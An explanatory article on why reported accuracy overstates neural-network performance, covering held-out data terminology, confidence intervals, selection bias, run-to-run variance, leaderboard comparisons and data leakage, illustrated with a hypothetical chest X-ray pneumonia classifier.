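# Why reported accuracy overstates how well neural networks perform, and how to test their robustness

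## What a reported accuracy measures

A neural network is a computer program that depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples. A network that sorts inputs into categories, such as X-rays with and without signs of pneumonia, is a classifier. Developers usually summarize its quality by its accuracy, the share of inputs it gets right. They normally measure accuracy on examples kept out of training, but those examples mostly come from the same source as the training examples, often the same hospital archive or web scrape. In use, the network receives other inputs and often does worse. Developers also tend to try many versions and report the best, which raises the published figure.

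Robustness is how well performance holds when the inputs, the setting or the wording change in ways that should not change the right answer. A reported accuracy estimates something narrower than most readers suppose, and it gives almost no information about robustness.

### Training, validation and test data

*Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) traces the standard vocabulary to a 1996 book by the statistician Brian Ripley. In Ripley's scheme, the network learns its parameters from the training set. The validation set is for tuning hyperparameters, the settings that training leaves open, such as the number of units in a layer. The test set is only for assessing a "fully-specified classifier", one for which every choice has already been made.

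If developers ignore that restriction and choose between versions by their test scores, each score depends partly on how good the version is and partly on which examples are in the test set. The top version probably scored higher than its quality alone would explain, so the same examples can't then give an independent measure of that quality. Keevers (2019), in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, argues more generally that held-out data can be used to fit parameters, select a model or get an unbiased estimate of performance, but that one test set can't be used for all of these at once, because information leaks from it into the model.

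The second condition is that a held-out score is a fair estimate only for new examples from the same source, which papers call independent and identically distributed, or "i.i.d.", data. Keevers illustrates this with a model that predicts students' marks at several schools. Holding back random students measures how well the model does on new students at schools in the training data, while holding back whole schools measures how well it does at schools outside the training data. Both are valid held-out scores, but they can differ a lot. Most medical classifiers are in the same situation, with patients in place of students and hospitals in place of schools.

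Ordinary held-out testing can't detect a change in the source of the data, because the held-out examples share the peculiarities of the original collection. Keevers gives the cautionary example of Google Flu Trends, which predicted influenza outbreaks accurately for several years and then suddenly got their timing and intensity wrong.

### Two meanings of "validation"

In medicine, "validation" means nearly the opposite of what it means in machine learning. To validate a diagnostic tool is to confirm that the finished tool works in the clinic, which machine-learning researchers would call testing. Walston and colleagues cite a well-known example of the confusion, a 2016 paper by Gulshan and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA* on detecting diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. Most of its authors were AI specialists who used the machine-learning terms elsewhere, but in *JAMA*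 they called the validation set the "tuning set" and the test set the "validation set". A team that later reproduced the work switched the terms back.

*Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2020) classifies 201 papers on diagnosis from medical images by how they used the word. It meant tuning in 118 papers (58.7%), testing in 74 (36.8%), and both in 9. Usage hardly differed between medical and non-medical journals. About a third of the studies (68) had no held-out data for testing. Kim and colleagues worry that readers will mistake a tuning score for a test result and overestimate the system, but they did not measure how many readers do.

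Guideline writers now mostly avoid the word "validation". *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) discourages it and recommends "internal testing" for testing on a held-out part of the original data and "external testing" for testing on data from, say, another institution. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, uses "evaluation data" instead and requires that no participant in those data also appear in the data used for training, tuning or model selection.

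Regulators disagree about what "validation" means, so a firm selling the same diagnostic software in the EU and the US would have to use the word in two senses. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act follows machine-learning usage. It defines validation data as data for evaluating and tuning a trained system, and requires separate "testing data" for an independent evaluation. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), defines validation as objective evidence that a device consistently meets the requirements of its intended use, and recommends that manufacturers avoid using the word for training and tuning.

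In machine learning, validation accuracy is the share of correct answers on data held back from training or, strictly, on the data used to choose between versions of a model. External validation is a medical term for testing a finished model on data from another place, time or population. Walston and colleagues count data from a later date as external, but *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a 2022 systematic review, treats testing on such data as a weak form of external validation. Even a strong external test covers only some places and dates, which is a good reason to accept Collins and colleagues' remark that there is "no such thing as a validated prediction model".

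### The formula and its sampling error

Accuracy is a simple fraction:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of correct answers}}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of test examples. Let *p* be the accuracy that the classifier would reach on an endless supply of examples from the same source. Each test example is then like the toss of a weighted coin that comes up "correct" with probability *p*. One toss has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *n* independent tosses has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and *p*:

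$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Since *p* is unknown, one estimates the standard error by using the measured score in its place. The score falls within 1.96 standard errors of *p* about 95% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

Suppose, here and in every later check, that a team trains a classifier to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from one hospital. The team builds eight versions, scores them on the same 1,000 held-back images and reports the accuracy of the best one, which got 950 right, or 95%. The team calls these images a test set, but it used them to choose the best version, so they are a validation set in Ripley's sense.

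The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or 0.0069. Multiplied by 1.96 this gives 0.0135, so the 95% interval is about plus or minus 1.4 points, from 93.6% to 96.4%. An exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives almost the same range, 93.5% to 96.3%. Both intervals reflect only sampling error. They don't account for the selection among eight versions, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high (the winner's curse).

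The interval shrinks slowly as *n* grows, because its width is proportional to 1/√*n*. It would be plus or minus 4.3 points with 100 images and about 0.4 with 10,000. Accuracies nearer to 50% have wider intervals. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that with 10,000 images the 95% interval is at most plus or minus 1 point, whatever the accuracy.

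The formula also requires independent examples, and medical images often aren't independent. Suppose the 1,000 X-rays came from 500 patients, two from each, and the classifier always got both of a patient's images right or both wrong. The set would then carry only as much information as 500 images, and the interval would be plus or minus 1.9 points.

### Three parts of a gap between two scores

Now suppose somebody scores the same classifier on new data and gets a lower figure. Recht and colleagues had this happen with two standard collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, after they gathered fresh test images by the original recipes. To work out why, they split the difference into three parts. Their equation is in terms of error (the share of wrong answers, one minus accuracy), so a worse result on the new data makes the left side negative:

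$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

Here $L_S$ is the error on the old test set and $L_{S'}$ is the error on the new one. $L_D$ is the error over everything the old source could produce, and $L_{D'}$ is the same for the new source. The equation is true by arithmetic, because $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ cancel.

$L_S - L_D$ is the adaptivity gap. It arises when developers fit their choices to the old test set, which makes the error on that set lower than the error on the source as a whole. Training on the test set is the extreme case, and tuning hyperparameters on it is a milder one. If nobody had used the old test set to make choices, this term would contain only sampling error.

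$L_D - L_{D'}$ is the distribution gap, the effect of drawing data from a different source. Extra data doesn't remove it, because it isn't due to chance. The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* lists typical medical causes under "data drift": differences in practice between clinics, and changes over time in patients, diseases and methods of data collection. A change in the mix of patients can be enough. Suppose the X-ray classifier detects 83% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 98% of healthy patients. If 20% of patients are ill, its accuracy is 0.2 × 83% + 0.8 × 98% = 95%. If half are ill, its accuracy is 90.5%, even though its detection and clearance rates are unchanged.

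$L_{D'} - L_{S'}$ is the sampling error of the new test set. Recht and colleagues call it the generalization gap, which can be confusing because people also use "generalization" for handling new data in general. The square-root formula gives the error's likely size, using the new set's *n*.

With invented figures, let the X-ray classifier have an error of 5% on its 1,000 images and 10% on a set from a second hospital. Let the true error rates, which no one can observe, be 6% at the first hospital and 9.5% at the second. Then

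$$5 - 10 = (5 - 6) + (6 - 9.5) + (9.5 - 10) = -1 - 3.5 - 0.5$$

In this case, most of the fall is due to the change of hospital, and one point of it is accuracy the model never had. But the team sees only the 5 and the 10, and nobody can tell from one model and one new test set how much of the fall comes from fitted choices and how much from different data.

Recht and colleagues tested for the effect of tuning by scoring many models from about a decade of research. Later models are the product of more tuning on the same old test set, so if tuning explained the drop in accuracy, their advantage over earlier models should shrink on new images. A simpler method, which requires planning ahead, is for a dataset's makers to split a larger pool in two at the start and hide one half for years. Both halves would then come from the same source, so there would be no distribution gap. Recht and colleagues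 knew of no such reserve for either dataset, but a hospital team could easily set one aside.

### Kinds of robustness

A model can be robust to one kind of change and fail on another. *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) distinguishes several kinds of robustness. Robustness to natural shift concerns inputs that differ from the training data in ways that occur in the world, such as images from a new scanner or an unusual angle. Robustness to corruption concerns ordinary test images that testers have deliberately degraded, for instance with blur or heavy compression. Adversarial robustness concerns inputs with small alterations, found by search, that make the model misclassify them although a person would see almost no difference. Spratling also includes the ability to reject inputs that belong to none of the known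 categories. If the pneumonia classifier is given an X-ray of a knee, none of its answers is correct, but it may still give one with high confidence.

Language models also need robustness to rewording, meaning that they should give the same answer when a question is phrased differently. Robustness across repeated runs matters for every sort of network. A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and training a classifier twice from different random starting values produces two different classifiers. Tejani and colleagues include "initial conditions" among the things that researchers should vary in imaging studies. Keevers distinguishes the performance of one trained model from the average performance of the training method over the many training sets it might have had. A hospital that buys the finished pneumonia classifier needs to know how that particular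 model performs. If it plans to retrain the classifier on its own X-rays, it needs to know the method's average performance, and a single score from one training run is poor evidence for that.

Training that improves a classifier's performance on one kind of image can worsen it on another. In earlier work that Spratling reviews, training that made classifiers harder to attack also lowered their accuracy on ordinary images, and methods that helped with corrupted images typically gave little protection against attack. So calling a classifier "robust" means little without saying what kind of change it is robust to. Spratling adds that the distinction between data from the training distribution and data from another is arbitrary, since every image outside the training set is new to the classifier. That seems right, and it is another reason to describe a test by what changed, such as the scanner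 or the amount of blur.

### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that need only the published report and some arithmetic, because they take little effort and the later checks are hard to interpret without them. If the X-ray classifier scored 90% on 300 images from a second hospital, that figure alone would have a margin of error of plus or minus 3.4 points, so a further drop of 2 points at a third hospital might be chance. And if copies of some test images had been in the training data, a drop at the second hospital would look like poor performance on new patients when the original 95% had been too high from the start.

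| Check, in order | What it can detect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Count the versions and the test examples, and compute the interval | A score too high through selection; differences within the range of chance | Faults in the test data |
| Inspect the test data | Leaked or memorised examples; wrong labels | Performance on data from elsewhere |
| Score the finished model on newly collected data | A real fall in accuracy, from fitted choices or a changed source | Which of the two caused it, if there is only one model; changes that the new data happen not to contain |
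| Alter the inputs, reword the questions, repeat the runs | The particular changes that make the model fail; unstable answers | How often those changes occur in use |

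## Checking for selection and chance

The X-ray team's 95% is the best of eight scores on the same 1,000 images. To see how much of it could be luck, suppose each of the eight versions would get 94% right on an endless supply of X-rays from that hospital.

### The best of eight equal versions

Each version's score has a standard error of √(0.94 × 0.06 / 1,000), or 0.75 points. With this many images, the scores closely follow a bell curve, so each score is about 94 + 0.75*Z*, where *Z* is a random draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The 94 is the same for all eight versions, so the one with the largest *Z* has the highest score.

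Assume for now that the versions' errors are independent. If Φ(*z*) is the probability that one draw falls below *z*, then all eight fall below it with probability Φ(*z*)⁸. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest draw, and the mean of that density is

$$m_8 = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \cdot 8\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^7\,dz \approx 1.42$$

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The expected best score is therefore

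$$94 + 0.75 \times 1.42 \approx 95.1$$

If eight versions are all 94% accurate, the best score among them should be about 95%. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general rule that when *N* candidates differ only in noise, the best score is too high by $m_N$ times the noise's standard deviation, on average. This multiplier is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so the first few extra attempts cause most of the overstatement.

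The calculation doesn't prove that the team's versions are equal. If one is better, it wins more often on merit, and luck adds less to the winning score. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves, for a model of repeated scoring, that true differences can only reduce the bias. So 1.07 points is the worst case for eight versions with this much noise.

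Selection can also happen with a single candidate, if the team keeps it only when it scores better than the old version. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses this for automated systems that propose changes to a language model and keep the ones that seem to help. Suppose a change makes the X-ray classifier 0.75 points worse, and the measured difference has a standard error of 0.75 points. About one time in six, the change will look like an improvement, and the measurement will then be too favourable by 1.15 points on average.

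### Why shared errors shrink the effect

Real versions don't make independent errors. Networks trained on the same X-rays tend to miss the same faint cases, and an easy batch of test images raises all eight scores together. Luck that all the versions share can't decide which of them wins, so only the remaining luck inflates the winner's score. If ρ is the correlation between two versions' errors, the expected excess becomes

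$$m_N \times \text{standard error} \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. They therefore disagreed on 15% instead of 38%, so 1 − ρ is about 15/38, or 0.4, and the correlation ρ is about 0.6. Twenty networks picked at random from an automated design search on CIFAR-10, with 96.8% accuracy, have nearly the same ρ. With that correlation, the X-ray team's expected excess falls from 1.07 to 0.68 points, and its expected best score falls to 94.7%.

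An excess of this size is common on public leaderboards. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated an excess of between 0.09 and 3.86 points for the top position on 14 language model leaderboards. The two largest estimates came from tests with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 systems shared the lead with 79.2%, and the estimated excess was 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were less than 0.9 points.

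To check their correction, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on a random half of each benchmark and rescored them on the other half. The top model's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 after it. Using only half the tasks makes this error about √2 times as large as it would be on the full benchmark. The correction accounts only for luck in which tasks the benchmark contains, not for contamination or for developers submitting only their best attempts.

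### Repeated runs of one program

A team can get different scores by rerunning the same program. Fleuret's course handout *Proper evaluation protocols* describes training a network 100 times on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, changing only the random starting values of the parameters. The median run misclassified 1.0% of the 10,000 test images, the best 0.82% and the worst 1.3%. Someone who published only the best run could claim nearly a fifth fewer errors than the median run without having improved the method.

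The luckiest network would probably not do much better on new digits, judging from a much larger experiment on CIFAR-10. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network 60,000 times and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. Scores on the full test set had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but Jordan estimates that the standard deviation of the networks' true accuracies was only 0.03 points.

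Jordan also derives a formula for the variance between runs on a fixed test set when there are two classes. It is roughly the error rate divided by twice the number of test images. With a 6% error rate and 1,000 images, the standard deviation is √(0.06 / 2,000), or 0.55 points. If the X-ray team's eight "versions" were eight runs of one program, the best would score about 94.8% on average, and the hospital would gain almost nothing by choosing it.

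BERT-Large, an older language model, was one exception. When it was fine-tuned (trained further on a new task), its true accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 2 points. Picking a good run made sense there, provided that its final score came from data not used to pick it. Runs also differed more on data unlike the training set. The standard deviation was 0.26 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings, and 0.03 on ordinary ImageNet images. Robustness scores can vary far more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found a gap of 83 points between the best and worst of ten runs in certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof shows that no small alteration can cause an error.

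Starting values are only one source of variation. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source at a time, 200 times each, on five tasks. Resampling the data caused the most variance, largely because a finite test set measures accuracy imprecisely. Starting values usually caused less than half as much, and the hyperparameter search caused about as much as starting values. The total variation was about as large as the typical published improvement on the same benchmarks. The balance can differ elsewhere. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs of a fine-tuned language model was roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually quote.

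A report on a training method should give the number of runs, their mean and their standard deviation. The runs should vary the data split, the starting values and the hyperparameter search if computing resources permit. A report on a single finished network should give its score on images that were not used to choose it. In Fleuret's case, an honest summary would be "a median error of 1.0% over 100 runs, ranging from 0.82% to 1.3%".

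### An interval for one model

The square-root formula is fine for 950 correct answers out of 1,000, but it fails on small test sets and near 100%. For 19 correct out of 20 it gives an interval from 85% to 105%, and for 20 out of 20 it gives an interval with no width. Wilson's interval, which dates from 1927, avoids both problems. With $\hat p$ for the measured accuracy and *z* = 1.96, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

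This gives 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20, and 93.5% to 96.2% for the X-ray classifier.

In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) tested how often such intervals contain the true value. A good 95% interval should do so about 95% of the time. They used 24 medical-imaging tasks, with 19 trained models for each, and fitted a smooth distribution to every model's results. They then treated that distribution as the truth, drew thousands of artificial test sets from it, and computed an interval from each set.

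Even with as few as 10 test images, Wilson's 95% interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. The square-root formula did poorly, and the exact Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary. Wilson's interval is the sensible default, but no formula can give a precise estimate from a tiny test set. With 10 images, the typical interval was about 50 percentage points wide. All three methods assume independent examples and no selection.

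### A bootstrap for complex metrics

The metric that matters most can be much less certain than accuracy. If 200 of the 1,000 X-rays show pneumonia, the classifier's 83% detection rate is based on those 200 images alone, so its margin of error is plus or minus 5.2 points, compared with 1.4 for accuracy. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection and clearance rates, has a margin of about 2.6 points. Many other metrics have no convenient formula for the margin, so researchers estimate it with the bootstrap.

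El Jurdi, Varoquaux and Colliot (2023), in *Confidence intervals for performance estimates in 3D medical image segmentation*, describe the usual way to compute a 95% confidence interval. From a test set of *n* cases, one draws *n* cases at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and computes the metric on this new set. After repeating this many times (they used 15,000 repetitions), one sorts the results and takes the values at the 2.5% and 97.5% points as the ends of the interval. If patients contributed several images each, one should draw patients instead of images.

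This version is the percentile bootstrap, which André and colleagues found the most dependable across metrics. The version software calls "basic" was nearly always the worst. A more elaborate one, BCa, did well for averages but failed badly for medians, and got worse as the test set grew. Metrics that give each class equal weight need more data. Intervals for balanced accuracy needed about 150 images to be as reliable as intervals for accuracy were with 50. Most of the bad failures in classification came from test sets with classes of very unequal size. This makes sense, since resampling the same five rare cases can't show how other cases of that class might differ.

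The ordinary bootstrap also fails when the question is which model is best. If two models are equally good and one is ahead by luck, every resample starts from that lead as if it were real. Xu and colleagues instead draw fewer tasks, 268 of the 500 on SWE-bench Verified, so that the noise in each draw tends to outweigh small accidental leads. They rank the models again in each draw, measure how far the winner's score exceeds its original score, and multiply the average excess by √(268/500) to adjust for the full sample size. The same draws show how uncertain the ranking is. Either of the two leaders could plausibly have come anywhere from first to sixth, and the benchmark couldn't separate the 13 systems in the leading group.

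### A paired comparison for two models

Suppose a rival classifier gets 940 of the same 1,000 X-rays right, and the team's gets 950. The two intervals overlap, but checking for overlap wastes information, because both models saw the same images. Only the images on which they disagree can show which is better. Let *b* be the number that only the first model got right, and *c* the number that only the second got right. The lead is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

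$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

If *b* is 35 and *c* is 25, the lead is 1 point plus or minus 1.5, which could easily be chance. If *b* is 12 and *c* is 2, the lead is still 1 point, but the margin is only 0.7. McNemar's test also checks whether a lead could be chance, by treating each disagreement as a fair coin toss. Tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 2 about 1.3% of the time, and at least as unevenly as 35 to 25 about a quarter of the time. Readers can't calculate this from two published accuracies, which is a good reason for authors to release their models' answers to each item.

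The test compares two finished networks. Comparing two training methods requires training each several times and pairing the runs. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) did this with three runs for each variant of an image recogniser. One variant led by 0.10 points, with an interval from −0.62 to +0.82. Three runs give a poor estimate of how much runs vary, so the interval multiplies the standard error by 4.30 instead of 1.96. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest instead using the probability that one method beats the other in a single paired run, and recommend claiming an improvement only if it is at least 75%.

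### Many comparisons and a final test

If each interval misses the true value 5% of the time, then in a large enough set of intervals at least one will miss fairly often. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With eight versions, each interval may then miss only 0.625% of the time, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.73 and the X-ray classifier's margin from 1.4 to 1.9 points. The probability that all eight intervals contain their true values is then at least 95%, so the same is true of the interval for the best-scoring version. That version's reported score is still too high, but the wider interval allows for this.

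The correction is too cautious for similar models, because testing eight of them gives fewer than eight independent chances of a misleading result. Mania and colleagues calculate that ImageNet's 50,000 validation images could be used to measure the accuracy of about 257,000 models to within 1 point, all at once, even ignoring the models' similarity. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold.

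The correction is too weak if the team designed each version after seeing the previous scores. The number of versions it *might* have built is then much larger than eight, and in the worst case the error grows like √(*k*/*n*) for *k* versions instead of √(log *k*/*n*). It is also impossible to correct for attempts that nobody recorded. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) doesn't estimate how common such practices are, but it lists 44 ways to inflate a result, including keeping the best of many random seeds, reporting one run without error bars and going back to tune after the test.

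A final test set avoids most of these difficulties. The team picks its best version by any method it likes, then scores that version once on 1,000 new X-rays. If all eight versions were 94% accurate, the expected result is 94%, so the drop from 95% doesn't mean anything went wrong. If the team has only 1,000 images, it can use half to choose a version and half to test it, though each half then gives a margin about 1.4 times as wide. The method fails if the team changes the classifier in response to the result and tests it again on the same images.

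### Oh's analysis of ten leaderboards

Many published leads are leads in an average over several datasets, and authors often describe them as "state of the art". Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined what lies behind such averages on ten public leaderboards, as they stood at the end of 2025. He took the top 20 models from each (14 on the two for time series) and compared every pair, 1,702 pairs in all. Let *A* be the model with the better average, *k* the number of datasets and $\delta_d$ the lead of *A* over *B* on dataset *d*. The three tests are:

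- **Effect size:** $\bar\delta / s_\delta$, the average lead divided by the standard deviation of the leads across datasets. *A* fails at 0.2 or below.
- **Share of datasets won:** $\frac{1}{k}\,\#\{d : \delta_d > 0\}$. *A* fails at 0.6 or below.
- **Breakdown point:** $\frac{1}{k}\min\{|S| : \bar\delta^{(-S)} \le 0\}$, where $\bar\delta^{(-S)}$ is the average lead without the datasets in *S*. This is the smallest share of datasets whose removal wipes out or reverses the lead. *A* fails at 0.2 or below.

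A model that scores 10 points higher than another on one dataset and half a point lower on nine others has an average 0.55 points higher, but fails all three.

The table gives the share of pairs that failed each test. The last column gives the share of pairs that differed significantly on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard paired test, applied across datasets.

| Leaderboard | Datasets | Effect size | Share won | Breakdown point | At least one | Wilcoxon significant |
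|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (exam questions) | 57 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 39% | 75% |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 22% | 39% | 36% | 44% | 49% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 30% | 35% | 32% | 46% | 9% |
| Open VLM (images with text) | 29 | 26% | 21% | 41% | 42% | 64% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 22% | 34% | 47% | 54% | 36% |
| TabArena, two classes (tables) | 30 | 28% | 38% | 59% | 61% | 44% |
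| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 44% | 42% | 52% | 59% | 7% |
| TabArena, numerical predictions | 13 | 3% | 47% | 55% | 58% | 38% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error (time series) | 72 | 29% | 46% | 57% | 62% | 58% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 55% | 60% | 75% | 75% | 65% |

Of the 1,702 pairs of models, 891 (52%) failed at least one test, although on four of the ten leaderboards fewer than half did. Failures were more common near the top, where people make the boldest claims. On HELM MMLU, 53% of pairs among the best 10 models failed, compared with 20% among the best 60.

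One objection is that a model has to pass three tests and the thresholds may be too strict. Oh replies that each threshold is lenient by the standards of earlier work, that the tests detect different weaknesses, and that the failure rate stays above 50% on every leaderboard if any single threshold is relaxed. The last claim is inconsistent with his own figures. If a model has to win only half of the datasets instead of 60%, the failure rate ranges from 35% to 75% across leaderboards and falls to 49% overall.

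Most of the result comes from the breakdown test, which 47% of pairs fail. The test is harder to pass than it looks because it deliberately removes the leader's best datasets. If the leads across datasets followed a bell curve, a model would need an effect size above 0.20 to pass the first test, about 0.25 to pass the second and 0.35 to pass the third. With 57 datasets, an effect size of 0.3 is statistically significant, so the breakdown test would reject some leads that are very unlikely to be luck.

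With few datasets, a lead can pass Oh's tests and still be due to chance. An effect size of 0.5 over eight datasets passes comfortably but isn't statistically significant. On Open ASR, 54% of pairs passed all three tests, but only 9% differed significantly. The objection is therefore right that the 52% isn't the share of leads due to luck. Oh's tests mostly measure how evenly a lead is spread over the datasets, and his finding that about half of these leads were small, uneven or dependent on a few good results holds up reasonably well. For such leads, he recommends writing "ranks first on this benchmark" and reporting the share of datasets won and the effect size, which authors can compute from scores they already have.

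## Checking the test data for leaks, memorised items and wrong labels

An interval around a score is reliable only if the test images are new to the classifier and correctly labelled. Leakage, where information about the test answers reaches the model or its makers before the test, violates the first condition and usually makes the score too high.

Suppose 300 of the team's 1,000 held-back X-rays came from patients who also had X-rays in the training data, and the classifier got all 300 right. It then got 650 of the other 700 right, so its accuracy on new patients is 650/700, or 92.9%, with a margin of error of 1.9 points. In general, if *A* is the reported accuracy, *f* the share of test images that leaked and *s* the accuracy on those images, the accuracy on the rest is

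$$\frac{A - f s}{1 - f}$$

A reader who knows *f* but not *s* can set *s* to 1 to get the lowest possible figure. If *s* is also 95%, the overlap didn't inflate the score. Here it almost certainly did. If the overlap made no difference and the images were independent, the chance of all 50 errors falling among the other 700 images would be about one in a hundred million. The comparison is less clear when the gap is small, because patients with several X-rays may be easier or harder to diagnose than others.

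### Duplicates and shared patients

One way to find copies is to shrink every image to a small grey thumbnail and compare each test image with each training image. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) did this for several public medical collections and examined pairs whose 64 × 64 thumbnails had a correlation above 0.98. In BUSI, a breast ultrasound collection, 20 of the 78 test images nearly duplicated a training or validation image, probably from the same patient. Only one of the 681 colonoscopy test images did. Copies can also appear in two test sets. Of the 60 images in one colonoscopy set, 55 were also in another, so pooled results count them twice.

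Different images can have similar thumbnails. Brain scans all show the same anatomy on a dark background, so *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) recommends checking suspected duplicates pixel by pixel. Chest X-rays also look alike, so the X-ray team should do the same.

A search for duplicate images won't find two different X-rays of the same patient. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the network may have learned to associate that patient's ribs or pacemaker with the diagnosis. Comparing patient identifiers across the two sets can reveal this overlap. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) argues that papers should report both checks, because passing one is little evidence of passing the other. Missing identifiers can make the patient check impossible to complete. In the chest X-ray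 collection QaTa-COV19, no known test patient appears in the training data, but 2,354 training images have no patient identifier.

Leaks between training and test data can more than triple a score. *CTSCAN* (2026) trained the same network on chest CT scans under two splits and measured its Dice score, the overlap between the region the network marks and the correct one, from 0 to 1. The score was 0.67 when slices from the same patients were in both the training and test sets, and 0.21 when each patient's slices were kept in a single set. This is probably close to the worst case, because neighbouring slices of a scan are almost identical.

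Sometimes the only sign of a leak is a score that looks too good. Entrants in a 2019 contest on leukaemia cell images got modest scores, but later papers reported near-perfect scores on the same collection. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) suggests that part of the increase may come from splitting the data by image instead of by patient.

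Test images can also come from the same hospitals as the training images. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) compared the training data of pathology models with four test sets from a large cancer archive. Overlap by hospital was always higher than overlap by patient, even where removing shared patients seemed to have worked. Hospital overlap matters only if the developers claim that the model works at other hospitals.

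### Errors in preparing and splitting the data

Many teams process all their data before splitting it into training and test sets. They may fill in missing values or choose the most useful measurements with the test cases included. Some copy rare cases to balance the classes, and the copies then end up in both sets. The code reveals the problem if a step that learns from the data comes before the split. Teams can measure the effect by splitting first, repeating the step on the training data alone and checking whether the score falls.

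A feature can also contain the answer. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included the use of blood-pressure drugs. The usual sign is a feature that would be unavailable when making a real prediction, or a single feature that is almost enough on its own to predict the answer. Such features are harder to spot in images. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* used a brain tumour collection in which almost all the tumour-free images came from one source, so a network could score well by recognising that source's scanner. Such a cue is called a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the answer in the collected data but not in general. A network that still does well when given only the borders of the images is probably using a shortcut.

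If a model is meant to predict the future, every record in the test set should be later than every record in the training data. Shuffling the records before the split breaks this order, so the model trains on some events that happened after the ones it is tested on. If the records have dates, this is easy to check by comparing the earliest test date with the latest training date.

### Tuning on the test set

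Test data also leaks when developers use test scores to choose between versions of a network. *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results* (Li and Qin, 2026) describes how this became normal in research on marking organs and tumours in 3D scans. Several of the field's standard datasets have no validation set, so some researchers save the network at many points during training and report whichever copy scores best on the test set. Others then have to do the same to compete.

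In Li and Qin's comparison of published results, using the best saved copy of the network instead of the one from the end of training raises the Dice score of one method, TraCoCo, from 81.80% to 83.36% on a set of pancreas scans. On heart scans the difference is about 0.6 points. For Li and Qin's own method, the median over five runs rises by 0.45 to 1.14 points on these two datasets. Gains of this size matter because the three best earlier results for saved copies on the same pancreas task are within 0.6 points of each other. A result from the "best" checkpoint is suspect if the paper mentions no validation set.

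Li and Qin recommend reporting the final network as well as the best copy. If a test set has already been used during development, the remedy is new test data. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) reports that development versions of its model had already been scored on the main test. The paper adds two test sets, of 76 and 316 cases, on which no model had been run before the final version was fixed.

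### Leakage across the sciences

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers checked machine-learning papers in their own field for errors. In 2023 they had 22 reviews from 17 fields, which found errors in 294 papers, and every review found leakage. The latest count on their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, from May 2024, is 648 papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields.

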